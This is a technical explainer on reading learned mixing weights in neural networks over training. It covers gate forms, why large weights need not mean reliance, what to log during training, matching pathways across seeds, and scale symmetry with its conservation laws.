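# Reading learned mixing weights over training: what they show about the pathways a network relies on

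## Mixing weights and what it means to rely on a pathway

A mixing weight is a number that multiplies the output of one part of a neural network before the network adds that output to the outputs of other parts. Networks with mixing weights run several computations on the same input and combine the results in proportions that emerge from training. Each of those computations is a pathway, or branch. For n pathways $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and an input $x$, the combined output is

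$$y = a_1 f_1(x) + a_2 f_2(x) + \dots + a_n f_n(x)$$

and the numbers $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the mixing weights. Most designs have only a few per layer, so logging them throughout training costs next to nothing, and it is natural to read the largest as marking the pathway on which the network relies most. That reading is an inference with several steps, and it can fail at any of them.

Picture a layer in an image network. One pathway is a convolution, which computes each position of its output from a small window of neighbouring positions and applies the same pattern everywhere. The other is attention, which compares positions with one another and averages over those that match. Both deliver a vector of the same size at every position. The layer multiplies the attention vector by α and the convolution vector by β, and adds them. *On the Integration of Self-Attention and Convolution* (2021) proposes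 exactly this layer, under the name ACmix, with α and β as two trained numbers per layer. (The two pathways share most of their parameters, so "removing" one of them is less clean than it sounds.)

### Some basics

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers stored inside it, by gradient descent. A loss measures how wrong the network's predictions are on a batch of examples. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, then moves every parameter a small step that way. The curve of a mixing weight's values over many thousands of steps is called its trajectory. A checkpoint is a copy of all the parameters saved at one step, so a researcher can later load the network as it was then.

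Language models and many image models are transformers, stacks of layers with two sublayers each. The attention sublayer moves information between positions (word pieces or patches of an image), and the feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, transforms each position on its own. Neither replaces its input. A residual connection adds the sublayer's output to whatever came in:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l)$$

The residual stream is a running vector that passes through the whole network, with every sublayer adding to it. At any point, it is the starting vector for the word piece plus the outputs of all the sublayers so far, each with a weight of 1, as Sebastian Raschka explains on his website. An ordinary transformer is therefore already a mixture of pathways, with fixed mixing weights instead of learned ones.

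Normalisation layers sit between these parts and bring vectors to a standard size. RMSNorm, common in recent language models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a trained factor. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first. Both remove the overall length of the incoming vector, so doubling all the mixing weights just before such a layer changes almost nothing after it.

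### The forms a mixing weight takes

In the table, *p* is an unbounded number that is either a trained parameter or computed from the input.

| Form | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Free scalar | $a = p$ | any real number |
| Sigmoid gate | $a = \sigma(p) = 1/(1+e^{-p})$ | between 0 and 1 |
| Doubled sigmoid gate | $a = 2\sigma(p)$ | between 0 and 2 |
| Tanh gate | $a = \tanh(p)$, with $p = 0$ at the start | between −1 and 1 |
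| Softmax over n pathways | $a_i = e^{p_i} / \sum_j e^{p_j}$ | each between 0 and 1; together they sum to 1 |
| Doubly stochastic matrix | an n × n grid of weights | no entry below 0; every row and every column sums to 1 |

A gate is a mixing weight that a function such as the sigmoid or tanh keeps within a fixed range. A free scalar can go negative, in which case the layer subtracts the pathway. *On the Integration of Self-Attention and Convolution* plots the absolute values of α and β for this reason. The same number can also mean different things in different rows of the table. A weight of 0.9 is near the maximum of a sigmoid gate, but slightly below the midpoint of a doubled sigmoid gate, which ranges from 0 to 2 and reproduces the ordinary residual connection at 1.

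Starting values matter too. *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) gave each attention computation in an image transformer a sigmoid gate between attention by position, with weight σ(λ), and attention by content, with weight 1 − σ(λ). Every λ started at 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so position outweighed content by almost three to one before training. By contrast, a new pathway with a tanh gate that starts at zero adds nothing at first, which is useful when attaching it to a network that already works.

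Softmax weights sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. *Attention Residuals* (2026), a technical report from the company Moonshot AI, uses them to replace the fixed weights of 1 on earlier layers' outputs. The neutral value of a softmax weight is 1/n, where n is the number of sources. Moonshot's language model Kimi K3 has 93 layers in eight blocks, and its deepest mixing operations combine at most nine sources, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). With nine sources, a weight of 0.3 is nearly three times the neutral value, but with two it is below the neutral value of 0.5. A source's routing mass is the average weight it receives.

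The doubly stochastic matrix comes from a design called hyper-connections, which widens the residual stream into several parallel streams. Each sublayer reads a weighted sum of the streams and writes its output back to them with a second set of weights, while a matrix mixes the streams with one another. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, found that unconstrained matrices, multiplied together over the depth of a 27-billion-parameter model, could amplify signals up to 3,000 times. They made every entry positive and then rescaled the columns and rows in turn, for twenty rounds, so that each column and row summed to about 1. This reduced the largest amplification to roughly 1.6.

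These constraints leave the matrix with fewer free numbers than entries. With two streams, one number *t* determines the matrix, with *t* on the diagonal and 1 − *t* elsewhere; with four streams, nine numbers determine all sixteen entries. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) also proves that such a network acts on the mean of the streams exactly as an ordinary residual network does. The matrix affects only the differences between streams, so a striking entry is evidence only about those differences. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this constrained form as part of the DeepSeek-V4 series of language models.

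### Weights that stay fixed and weights that depend on the input

In ACmix, α is a parameter, so once training ends it is the same for every image, and each checkpoint has one value per layer. In other designs, a small computation sets the weight separately for each input.

Highway networks (2015) computed a sigmoid gate from each layer's input to set how much of that input passed through unchanged. ELMo, a 2018 language model, let users take a learned average of its layers, with one fixed weight per layer. *LAYA* (2025) contrasts this kind of fixed average, which it calls Scalar Mix, with weights that change from one input to the next.

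Recent language models tend to use mixing weights that depend on the input, sometimes combined with fixed ones. Hyper-connections add a trained constant to a term that varies with the input, and Xie and colleagues note that the factor multiplying the varying term starts small. Raschka describes an elaborate case in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has four residual streams. The model reads from them through 10,240 sigmoid gates, one for each coordinate of each stream, and writes to each stream through one doubled sigmoid gate.

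A weight of this kind has no single value to plot, so a curve shows its average over some set of inputs. An average of 0.5 may come from a gate that is 0.5 on every input or from one that is 0 on half the inputs and 1 on the rest.

### What "relies on" can mean

Saying that a network relies on a pathway may mean that the pathway's contribution is large, where the contribution is the vector added to the sum, or the mixing weight times the pathway's output. It may also mean that performance falls when the pathway is removed from the trained network and nothing else is changed. Or it may mean that a network trained without the pathway performs worse, even though it had the chance to adapt. These are different claims, and a small invented example can show how they differ.

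Suppose a network has to output x + 0.3z, where x and z are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. It has three pathways. Pathway A always outputs 1, with weight 5. Pathway B receives only x and outputs it, with weight 1. Pathway C receives both x and z but outputs only z, with weight 0.3. A later step subtracts the average output over the batch, as batch normalisation does, so A's contribution disappears and the network makes no errors.

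| Pathway | Average square of its contribution | Squared error after ablation | Squared error after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A makes by far the largest contribution but does nothing useful. Gradient descent never corrects this, because the loss is the same whatever A's weight is. Ablating B does the most damage to the trained network, but a network retrained without B performs just as well, because C also receives x and can learn to supply it. Retraining can't make up for the loss of C, because no other pathway receives z. The most important pathway is therefore A, B or C, depending on whether importance is measured by size of contribution, ablation or retraining.

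Redundancy like that between B and C can also mislead in the other direction. If two pathways supply the same information, removing either one from the trained network may do little harm. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) concludes that a harmless ablation does not by itself show that the network could do without the ablated component's work.

Real networks show at least part of this pattern. In *Long-Context Modeling via GSS-Transformer Hybrid Architecture with Learnable Mixing*, Torlak, Arslan and colleagues (2026) trained a 180-million-parameter language model with three parallel pathways in each layer: attention, a feed-forward network, and a gated state space, which keeps a compressed running summary of the text. They normalised each pathway's output before mixing, which makes the weights more comparable than they usually are. Averaged over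 the layers, the state space received 46.9% of the weight, attention 31.2% and the feed-forward pathway 21.9%.

Retraining the model without some of its pathways ranked them differently. The full model had a perplexity of 16.42 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Perplexity was 16.82 without the state space and 20.69 without attention. A model with attention as its only pathway reached 16.32, slightly better than the full model. Torlak and colleagues report the spread over training runs only for the full model (±0.09), so this 0.10 improvement may be noise, but the increase of more than four points without attention is very unlikely to be.

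They conclude that use and necessity are distinct, and describe the state space as the "main workhorse" when both pathways are present. The second claim rests largely on the mixing weights. No ablation of the trained network supports it, so it is unclear how much performance would drop if the state space were removed without retraining.

A retraining result also applies to a particular design, not to a type of pathway in general. Koutsiaris (2026), in *An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA–SSM Hybrid Language Model*, trained another hybrid of attention and a state space and got the reverse result. Perplexity was 239 without attention and 315 without the state space, compared with 231 and 240 for two versions with both. These are single runs of small, rather poor models, so they are weak evidence about state spaces in general. In ACmix, removing a pathway made less difference. An image network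 classified 81.9% of test images correctly with both attention and convolution, 81.3% with attention alone, and 80.5% with convolution alone.

### The inference in steps

People usually infer that a pathway is important if its mixing weight was free to move and training moved it to a large value. This inference rests on five premises, each with its own test.

1. *The weight was free to move.* The range of its formula, its starting value and the size of its gradients during training all bear on this.
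2. *It reached its value because that value lowers the loss.* Runs from other starting values, or with other training settings, can show whether something else put it there.
3. *A large weight means a large contribution.* This needs a measurement of the pathway's output as well as its weight, since halving the weight and doubling the output leaves the network's behaviour unchanged (scale symmetry).
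4. *The trained network performs worse without that contribution.* Ablation tests this.
5. *No other pathway could have taken over the work.* Only a retraining test reaches this far.

Not every claim needs all five. Someone who claims only that convolution supplies most of the output in the early layers needs just the first three. But papers often use wording that claims more than the evidence supports, even when they first describe the method. For example, d'Ascoli and colleagues say their gate governs the "relative importances" of position and content, and Torlak and colleagues write that their weights let the model learn the relative importance of each branch.

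Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, tested whether learned gate weights show which features a network relies on. Their network estimates four parameters of a simulated brain signal from seven summary features, such as total power and dominant frequency, and a small gating network computes a weight for each feature. They compared the size of each weighted feature with the loss of accuracy when they retrained the whole system without that feature. If the gates were faithful, the rank correlation between the two would be near +1. Over nine training runs, it averaged −0.61 for sigmoid gates and −0.56 for softmax gates.

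Total power was the most important feature in the retraining test by a factor of five, but it ranked last with the sigmoid gate. The network with sigmoid gates was as accurate as the one without gates, so poor performance does not explain the result. The weights alone, ignoring feature size, also correlated negatively with the retraining results, though more weakly (−0.30 and −0.21).

A ranking of seven features is coarse, and these gates act on inputs rather than on pathways that are summed. Still, the premises are the same, and at least one of them must have failed. Comparing the two ends of the chain cannot identify which. The layers after the gate may have amplified total power again, which would break the third premise. The two features with the largest gated values, dominant frequency and a statistic known as Hjorth mobility, both describe how fast the signal oscillates, so each may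 have substituted for the other during retraining, which would break the fifth. Deshmukh and colleagues leave open what the gates tracked instead.

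## What to log during training, and how often

Some evidence about a mixing weight is available only during training. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, which studies DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a finished language model with four residual streams. In the model's later layers, the matrices that mix the streams are close to the identity matrix, which passes every stream on unchanged. One possible explanation is that more mixing would hardly have lowered the loss. Another is that more mixing would have helped, but the normalisation that keeps the matrices doubly stochastic let too little of the gradient through. The final checkpoint is consistent with both, so only a record of training could separate them.

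### Before the first step

The first step is to set aside a probe batch, a fixed set of inputs on which to measure the network throughout training. With fresh inputs each time, an input-dependent weight would change even if the network stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues used a probe batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens (word pieces).

It also helps to log everything once at step 0, before any update, because later weights may still reflect how they were initialized. *cmHC* (2026) started the mixing matrices of one network near the identity and those of others near different permutation matrices, which reorder the streams without blending them. After 5,000 and 10,000 steps, the average matrix in each network was still close to its starting point. Someone who saw only step 10,000 of the first network could easily conclude that training had favoured keeping each stream in its place.

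### At each logged step

The log should include both the raw parameter and the weight that comes out of the sigmoid, tanh or softmax. When a sigmoid gate's parameter climbs from 4 to 6, its weight moves only from 0.982 to 0.998, so the weight alone looks settled while the parameter is still changing. Raw softmax parameters can also change without affecting the weights. For example, 2, 1, 0 and 5, 4, 3 both give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

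The log should also record each weight's sign. If it holds only absolute values, a curve that falls to zero and rises again could belong to a pathway that the network has begun to subtract.

A flat curve needs the gradient beside it, and preferably two gradients: one for the weight *a* and one for the raw parameter *p*. For a sigmoid gate they are related by

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = a(1-a)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

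where *L* is the loss. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but about 0.01 at a = 0.99. A large gradient for *a* with a tiny one for *p* means that the loss favours a change which the sigmoid is blocking. If both are tiny, there is little pressure to change. Plain gradient descent applies the factor twice, once in the gradient and once in turning the parameter's movement back into a movement of the weight, so the same pressure moves a gate at 0.5 about 640 times as far as one at 0.99. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, which cuts the ratio to roughly 25.

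The gradient from a single batch is mostly noise, so it's better to accumulate its mean and mean square between logged steps. A mean near zero with a large mean square suggests that different batches push the weight in opposite directions. Without logged gradients, you can't distinguish such a weight from one whose gradient is zero on every batch.

The same record should include the norm (length) of each pathway's output on the probe batch. The weight alone doesn't measure how much a pathway contributes, because halving the weight and doubling the output leaves their product unchanged (scale symmetry).

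The learning rate and the data schedule should share a time axis with the weights. Otherwise, a change caused by the data can look like something the network learned. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) tracks a measure called damping through the training of several language models, as part of an analysis of how adjacent layers cancel each other's output. In TinyLlama, damping rose by 0.065 between 2 and 2.5 trillion tokens, compared with at most 0.025 in any other interval. TinyLlama's developers had reported a data-loading issue, which they blamed for a jump in benchmark scores over the same stretch. The paper therefore bases its conclusion about training on two other models.

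A drop in the learning rate can cause a similar problem. In *Stripe Observation Guided Inference Cost-free Attention Mechanism*, Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tracked the weights that an attention module assigned to the channels of an image network. Most of the weights had almost stopped changing by epoch 30, when the learning rate fell by 90%. Their stability after that point is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because every later update was much smaller.

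Researchers also need saved checkpoints, because ablation requires the network itself. They can use a checkpoint to recompute weights and norms missing from the logs, but not the gradients that accumulated between two checkpoints. Continuing training from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser's internal state.

### Choosing the steps

Weights often change fastest at the beginning, so they should be logged frequently over the first few per cent of training. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) used public checkpoints of the language model OLMoE, starting at step 5,000 of 1.22 million. One correlation it measured was already close to its highest value at that first checkpoint, so the researchers had to track their own model from initialisation to see the rise.

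*PolyPythias* (2025) describes the public checkpoints of the Pythia language models, which were saved at step 0, then at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at every thousandth step to 143,000, for 154 checkpoints in all. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) combines a logarithmic grid with one point every 100 steps, which gives 2,203 checkpoints over 150,000 steps. Either pattern works for logging mixing weights, with extra points around changes in the learning rate or data.

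The learning rate also gives a rough upper limit on the logging interval. As *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) explains, each Adam step moves a parameter by about the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. A sigmoid gate moves at most a quarter as far as its parameter. With η = 0.0003, the gate therefore needs at least about 130 steps to move by 0.01, so logging every 100 steps will miss little.

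The logging interval can grow later in training. If successive steps were independent, a parameter with learning rate η would move only about η√D over D steps. *Representational drift in a code model* compares this estimate with the movement of weight matrices in one layer of OpenCoder, a language model for code. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the matrices moved 0.65 times the estimated distance early in training and 0.30 times late in training. These results are for ordinary weight matrices and may not apply to mixing parameters. A gate with a steady gradient can keep moving in one direction for a long time, and some designs give mixing parameters their own learning rate.

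Too few points also make it hard to tell whether a weight has stopped changing. *Chiaroscuro Attention* (2026) plots one gate over 18,062 steps, and the plot clearly shows it falling from 0.50 to a plateau near 0.22. *MixRoute* (2026) reports only four checkpoints for gates that blend three kinds of normalisation in a route-planning network, and describes the weights as evolving steadily. Four points can show little more than that the weights changed in one direction.

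### A logging loop and its cost

```
probe = fixed batch of held-out inputs
for step = 0 to last_step:
    if step in log_steps:
        run network on probe, without updating it
        for each place where pathways combine:
            save raw parameters and signed weights
            save spread of weights over tokens
            save norm of each pathway's output
        save step, tokens seen, learning rate, data source
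        save gradient mean and mean square; reset both
    if step in checkpoint_steps:
        save parameters and optimiser state
    compute loss and gradients on next training batch
    add mixing-weight gradients to running totals
    update parameters
```

The slowest part of logging is running the model on the probe batch. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) describes training a 120-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens in about six GPU-hours, or roughly 60,000 tokens per second. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so a probe batch as large as the one for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, around 524,000 tokens, would take about three seconds. Logging it 200 times would add about ten minutes, or 2.7% of the run. Using 64 sequences instead of 512 would reduce the added time to 0.3%.

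Each of this model's 24 sublayers has four reading weights and four writing weights per token. Saving all of them for the larger probe batch takes about 0.2 GB per logged step at two bytes per weight. A sensible compromise is to save summaries at every step and the full set of weights at only a few. A checkpoint with Adam's state takes about 1.4 GB at four bytes per number, so twenty checkpoints would take 29 GB.

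### When the weight depends on the input

The training loop should multiply each token's gate weight by its pathway's output length before averaging. A gate may open mostly where the output is large, in which case multiplying the separate averages understates the pathway's contribution. Suppose a gate is 1 on one token in ten, where the output has length 10, and 0 on all other tokens, where the output has length 1. The average weight is 0.1 and the average length is 1.9, which multiply to 0.19, but the actual average contribution is 1.0.

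The spread of the weights across inputs matters too. Huang and colleagues found that their channel weights barely varied between images, though they were computed separately for each one, so an average describes them well. But in *MixRoute*, the gates differed significantly between most pairs of input types, such as points scattered uniformly and points arranged in a ring. An average over a mixture of those types would depend on their proportions, so each type needs its own curve.

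### Three summaries

Zhao and colleagues condense thousands of weights into a few numbers per layer. Their effective number of streams works for any set of pathways whose shares $s_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

For shares of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, the squares add up to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.535, so the effective number is 1/0.535, or about 1.9. Four equal shares give 4, and a single pathway with all the weight gives 1. Softmax weights can be used directly, but sigmoid gates must first be divided by their sum. Averaging the shares before computing the effective number can give a different result from averaging afterward. If half the tokens have all their weight on one pathway and the other half have it all on another, the effective number is 1 for every token but 2 for the averaged shares. Zhao and colleagues average the shares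 within each sequence first.

Winner consistency is the fraction of tokens in a sequence that give their largest weight to the most common winning pathway. If pathway 1 wins on seven tokens out of ten, pathway 2 on two and pathway 3 on one, the winner consistency is 0.7. It doesn't measure how much the winner leads by. If every token gives the same pathway 0.26 and three others about 0.247 each, winner consistency is 1, although the effective number of pathways is almost 4.

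For a matrix *H* that mixes *n* streams, the mean absolute deviation from the identity matrix *I* is

$$\delta(H) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} |H_{ij} - I_{ij}|$$

For example, a mixing matrix for four streams might have 0.91 on the diagonal and 0.03 everywhere else. The four diagonal entries each differ from the identity matrix by 0.09 and the twelve others by 0.03. These differences total 0.72, which gives a mean deviation of 0.045 over the 16 entries. Complete mixing, with every entry at 0.25, gives 0.375, so 0.045 is 12% of that value.

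The highest possible value for a doubly stochastic matrix, 0.5 with four streams, belongs to a permutation that moves every stream to a new position and mixes nothing. This problem can occur in practice, since some networks in *cmHC* started near permutations other than the identity. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) uses a safer measure, the largest entry in each row, which is near 1 whenever streams pass through unmixed, even if their order changes. The paper separately counts how often that entry lies on the diagonal. Both measures should be computed from individual tokens' matrices, because an average of several different permutations looks like mixing.

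### Repeating the run and matching its pathways

It takes several runs, each plotted separately, to show which features of a curve depend on the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and usually the order of the data. Averaging the runs can hide the differences between them. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) reports an average loss of 6.77 for three seeds of a transformer design, but one had reached 4.98 and the other two were stuck near 7.67.

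Networks with the same loss can use their streams differently, so comparing losses across seeds isn't enough either. Alimaskina and colleagues trained a four-stream model with five seeds, found final validation losses within 0.0032 of one another, and took this as evidence that their qualitative conclusions were robust. Those conclusions concern how the network uses its streams, so comparing the streams' weights would have been the right test.

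Five runs of that model take about 30 GPU-hours, and for large models even two runs may be too many. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) recommends many seeds but finds that instability shows up early, so a few short runs can give a first indication of it.

Another problem with averaging curves over seeds is that it can combine different pathways when they are interchangeable. Attention and convolution in ACmix are distinct operations that can be matched across runs, but residual streams usually start as identical copies. Alimaskina and colleagues show that reordering the streams leaves the computation unchanged if the reading and writing weights are reordered to match and the mixing matrix *H* becomes $PHP^\top$, where *P* is the reordering. Stream 2 in one run therefore need not correspond to stream 2 in another. If one run has shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and another has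 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the averages are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The effective number of streams is 1.9 in each run but 2.9 for the averaged shares.

The three summaries above don't change when the streams are reordered, so you can safely average them over seeds without matching streams between runs. Curves for individual streams do need matching, but it shouldn't be based on the mixing weights, because pairing the largest weight in one run with the largest in another forces the runs to agree.

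It is better to match pathways by what they do on the probe batch. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) matches attention heads, the parallel attention computations within a layer, by the correlation of their outputs. The coordinates inside a head can also differ in order, so the method first matches those for every candidate pair of heads. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the best one-to-one pairing, although with only four pathways a program can try all 24 orders. The choice of similarity measure may not matter much, since *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) got very similar results from four of them.

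*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to match units across more than two runs without picking one run as the reference. It matches the hidden units of every run to a common average, recomputes the average, and repeats. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) instead takes each head and finds the most similar head in another run. Several heads can share the same match, so this doesn't give a relabelling, but it does test whether a counterpart exists. If the best matches are poor, the runs should stay on separate plots.

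It is best to do the matching once, at a late checkpoint, and keep those labels for the entire run. Repeating the matching at each step could hide a real exchange of roles during training.

### A published log

*Symbolic-Vector Attention Fusion for Collective Intelligence* (Xu, 2026) gives a compact example of a gate log. The network receives messages from software agents and splits each into seven fields. For each field, a sigmoid gate blends the incoming content with a vector computed from that content and local memory. The table shows average gate values on the validation set, along with the network's accuracy in deciding whether to accept a message.

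| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 30 | Epoch 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 0.331 | 0.392 | 0.369 | 0.426 | 0.490 | 0.497 |
| Focus | 0.006 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.192 | 0.248 | 0.295 |
| Issue | 0.005 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.148 | 0.206 | 0.239 |
| Commitment | 0.009 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.139 | 0.135 | 0.121 |
| Motivation | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.099 | 0.113 |
| Intent | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
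| Perspective | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| Accuracy | 72.8% | 74.5% | 77.2% | 77.0% | 78.5% | 78.7% |

The format is good because every gate appears at every logged epoch, next to a measure of performance. Xu concludes that the network discovered the importance of mood "without being told". However, the loss includes a term that penalises the network unless the mood gate exceeds the average of the others by 0.1 on accepted messages. The gap at epoch 1 is about 0.32, so the penalty doesn't account for all of it, but it did favour mood from the start.

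The table has no column for epoch 0, and by the end of epoch 1 the network had trained on 188,480 samples. Sigmoid gates often start near 0.5. If these did, mood's gate stood out after epoch 1 because it fell less than the other six. The later values can also be read in more than one way. Mood's gate rises from 0.331 to 0.497, but its share of the seven gates' total drops from 88% to 36%, and the effective number of fields rises from 1.3 to 4.5.

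The table doesn't show the spread over messages or seeds, so the dip in mood at epoch 10 could be noise. It has no gradients or learning rates, although Xu states that the learning rate started at 0.0003 and followed a cosine schedule. It also leaves out the lengths of the two vectors that each gate blends, so even a gate of 0.5 doesn't show that they contribute equally.

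## From a weight to the size of a contribution

Halving a mixing weight and doubling its pathway's output changes nothing in what the network computes, and the same holds for any factor c other than zero:

$$a f = \frac{a}{c}\,(c f)$$

That line proves scale symmetry. Two networks can therefore produce the same output for every input even though one has a mixing weight of 0.1 and the other a weight of 10.

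This matters only if training can turn f into cf. It can when the pathway ends in a linear layer, as attention and feed-forward sublayers normally do, because multiplying that layer's matrix and any bias by c multiplies the output by c. Since c can be negative, the sign of a free scalar is also arbitrary. A weight of −0.5 on f has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 on −f. A change of sign during training is still informative, because the contribution vanishes as the weight passes through zero.

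The form of the weight limits how far a change in it can be offset by rescaling the pathway's output. A sigmoid gate at 0.8 can fall to 0.4 without affecting the network if the pathway's output doubles, but the gate itself can't double because a sigmoid stays below 1. Softmax weights have to sum to 1, but any set of positive weights can still become any other if the outputs are rescaled to compensate. For example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 can become 0.5 and 0.5 if the first pathway's output grows by a factor of 1.8 and the second's shrinks to a fifth. When the weights depend on the input, rescaling usually compensates only approximately, because no shift in a sigmoid's parameter halves the gate on every input.

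The symmetry disappears if the network normalises each pathway's output just before mixing, with nothing trainable in between. Multiplying the pathway's last matrix by c then has no effect, so the mixing weights become comparable. But RMSNorm's trained factors can be multiplied by c instead, which restores the symmetry. The normalised weights in Torlak and colleagues' hybrid language model are therefore fully comparable only if the model's normalisation has no such factors.

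### Contribution norm and contribution share

The way around the problem is to measure the contribution itself. The contribution norm is its length, $\lVert a_i f_i \rVert$, and the contribution share compares it with the combined output y:

$$s_i = \frac{\langle a_i f_i,\; y\rangle}{\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. The contributions add up to y, so the numerators add up to the squared length of y, and the shares sum to 1.

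Suppose two pathways have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their outputs are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 10.

| | Weight | Output norm | Contribution norm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| Pathway 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.86 |

The squared length of the combined output is 0.64 + 4 = 4.64, which gives the shares in the last column. Pathway 1 has four times the weight of pathway 2 but contributes about a seventh of the squared length.

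Shares can also be negative or greater than 1. If one pathway contributes 3u and another −2u, where u is some vector, the output is u and the shares are 3 and −2. A negative share means that the contribution points against the combined output and makes it shorter. The pathway may still be useful, for instance by correcting an excess in the other one. How much its removal would matter depends on what comes next. If an RMSNorm directly follows, removing the −2u contribution would change nothing, because the RMSNorm turns 3u and u into the same vector. Removing the 3u contribution instead would leave −2u, which flips every sign in the output.

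A share of zero can be misleading too. Contributions of (1, 0) and (−1, 1) add up to (0, 1), so the first has a share of 0, but the output would be (−1, 1) without it. The norm of each contribution is therefore worth logging alongside its share. Norms that add up to much more than the length of the output are a sign of cancellation.

The shares depend on how the calculation treats the step that follows the sum. In the three-pathway example from the beginning, pathway A always adds 5 and has a share of 96%, although the next step subtracts that 5. If the subtraction is applied before the shares are computed, B has 92% and C has 8%. Applying RMSNorm's trained factors first can also change the shares, because they stretch some coordinates more than others. RMSNorm's division by a common length cancels, so the calculation can leave it out.

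The other detail is how to average over tokens. Suppose two contributions have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 on a token where the output's squared length is 100, and shares of 30 and −29 on another token, where they nearly cancel and the squared length is 0.01. The plain averages are about 15.5 and −14.5, which describe neither token. Summing the inner products over all tokens and dividing by the summed squared lengths gives 0.90 and 0.10.

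Researchers who study attention have made a similar correction to the common practice of reading an attention head's weights as the importance of each position in the text. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*, multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. In the language model BERT, the markers that separate sentences often receive large attention weights but add little because their vectors are short.

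### Why weights often carry some information anyway

Scale symmetry allows almost any weight for a given contribution, but gradient descent doesn't wander freely among them. To see why, write the pathway's output as Wh, where W is the matrix of its last layer and h is that layer's input. The loss L depends on a and W only through their product aW. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to that product, then

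$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \langle G, W\rangle, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = a\,G$$

Gradient flow is an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which every parameter moves at a speed equal to minus its gradient. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{d}{dt}a^2 = -2a\langle G, W\rangle, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\lVert W\rVert^2 = -2\langle W, aG\rangle = -2a\langle G, W\rangle$$

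where $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of W. The two rates are equal, so $a^2 - \lVert W\rVert^2$ stays constant throughout training. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved the same for every hidden neuron in a network with linear or ReLU activations (a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero): the squared norm of the weights coming in minus that of the weights going out never changes. The result also applies to pathways that add to a residual stream, since Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, show that a residual block obeys the same conservation laws as the block without its skip connection.

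Suppose two pathways start with the same mixing weight a and with last-layer matrices W of the same norm. Then a² − ‖W‖² is the same for both pathways throughout training, so the pathway with the larger |a| also has the larger ‖W‖. Ranking the pathways by |a| therefore gives the same order as ranking them by |a|‖W‖.

The matrix is also large enough that nearly all of the change in scale shows up in the mixing weight. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, whose entries start with a variance of 1/1,024, has a squared norm of about 1,024. If the mixing weight rises from 1 to 2, a² grows by 3, so the matrix's squared norm also grows by 3, to about 1,027, and its norm grows by only 0.15%. The length of the output still depends on h and on how W acts on it, and the conservation law does not determine either.

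Weight decay shrinks parameters by a small fraction at each step. If a and W decay at the same rate λ, it shrinks both a² and ‖W‖² at rate 2λ, so the difference between them shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. Eventually |a| equals ‖W‖, and the two grow or shrink together. The product |a|·‖W‖ is then a², so a pathway with twice the weight has four times the product. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this decay together with a correction for steps of finite size, which depends on how large the gradients on either side have been. The resulting formula closely matched the training of VGG-16, an image network. With strong enough weight decay, the difference in norms went to zero much as the simple exponential predicts.

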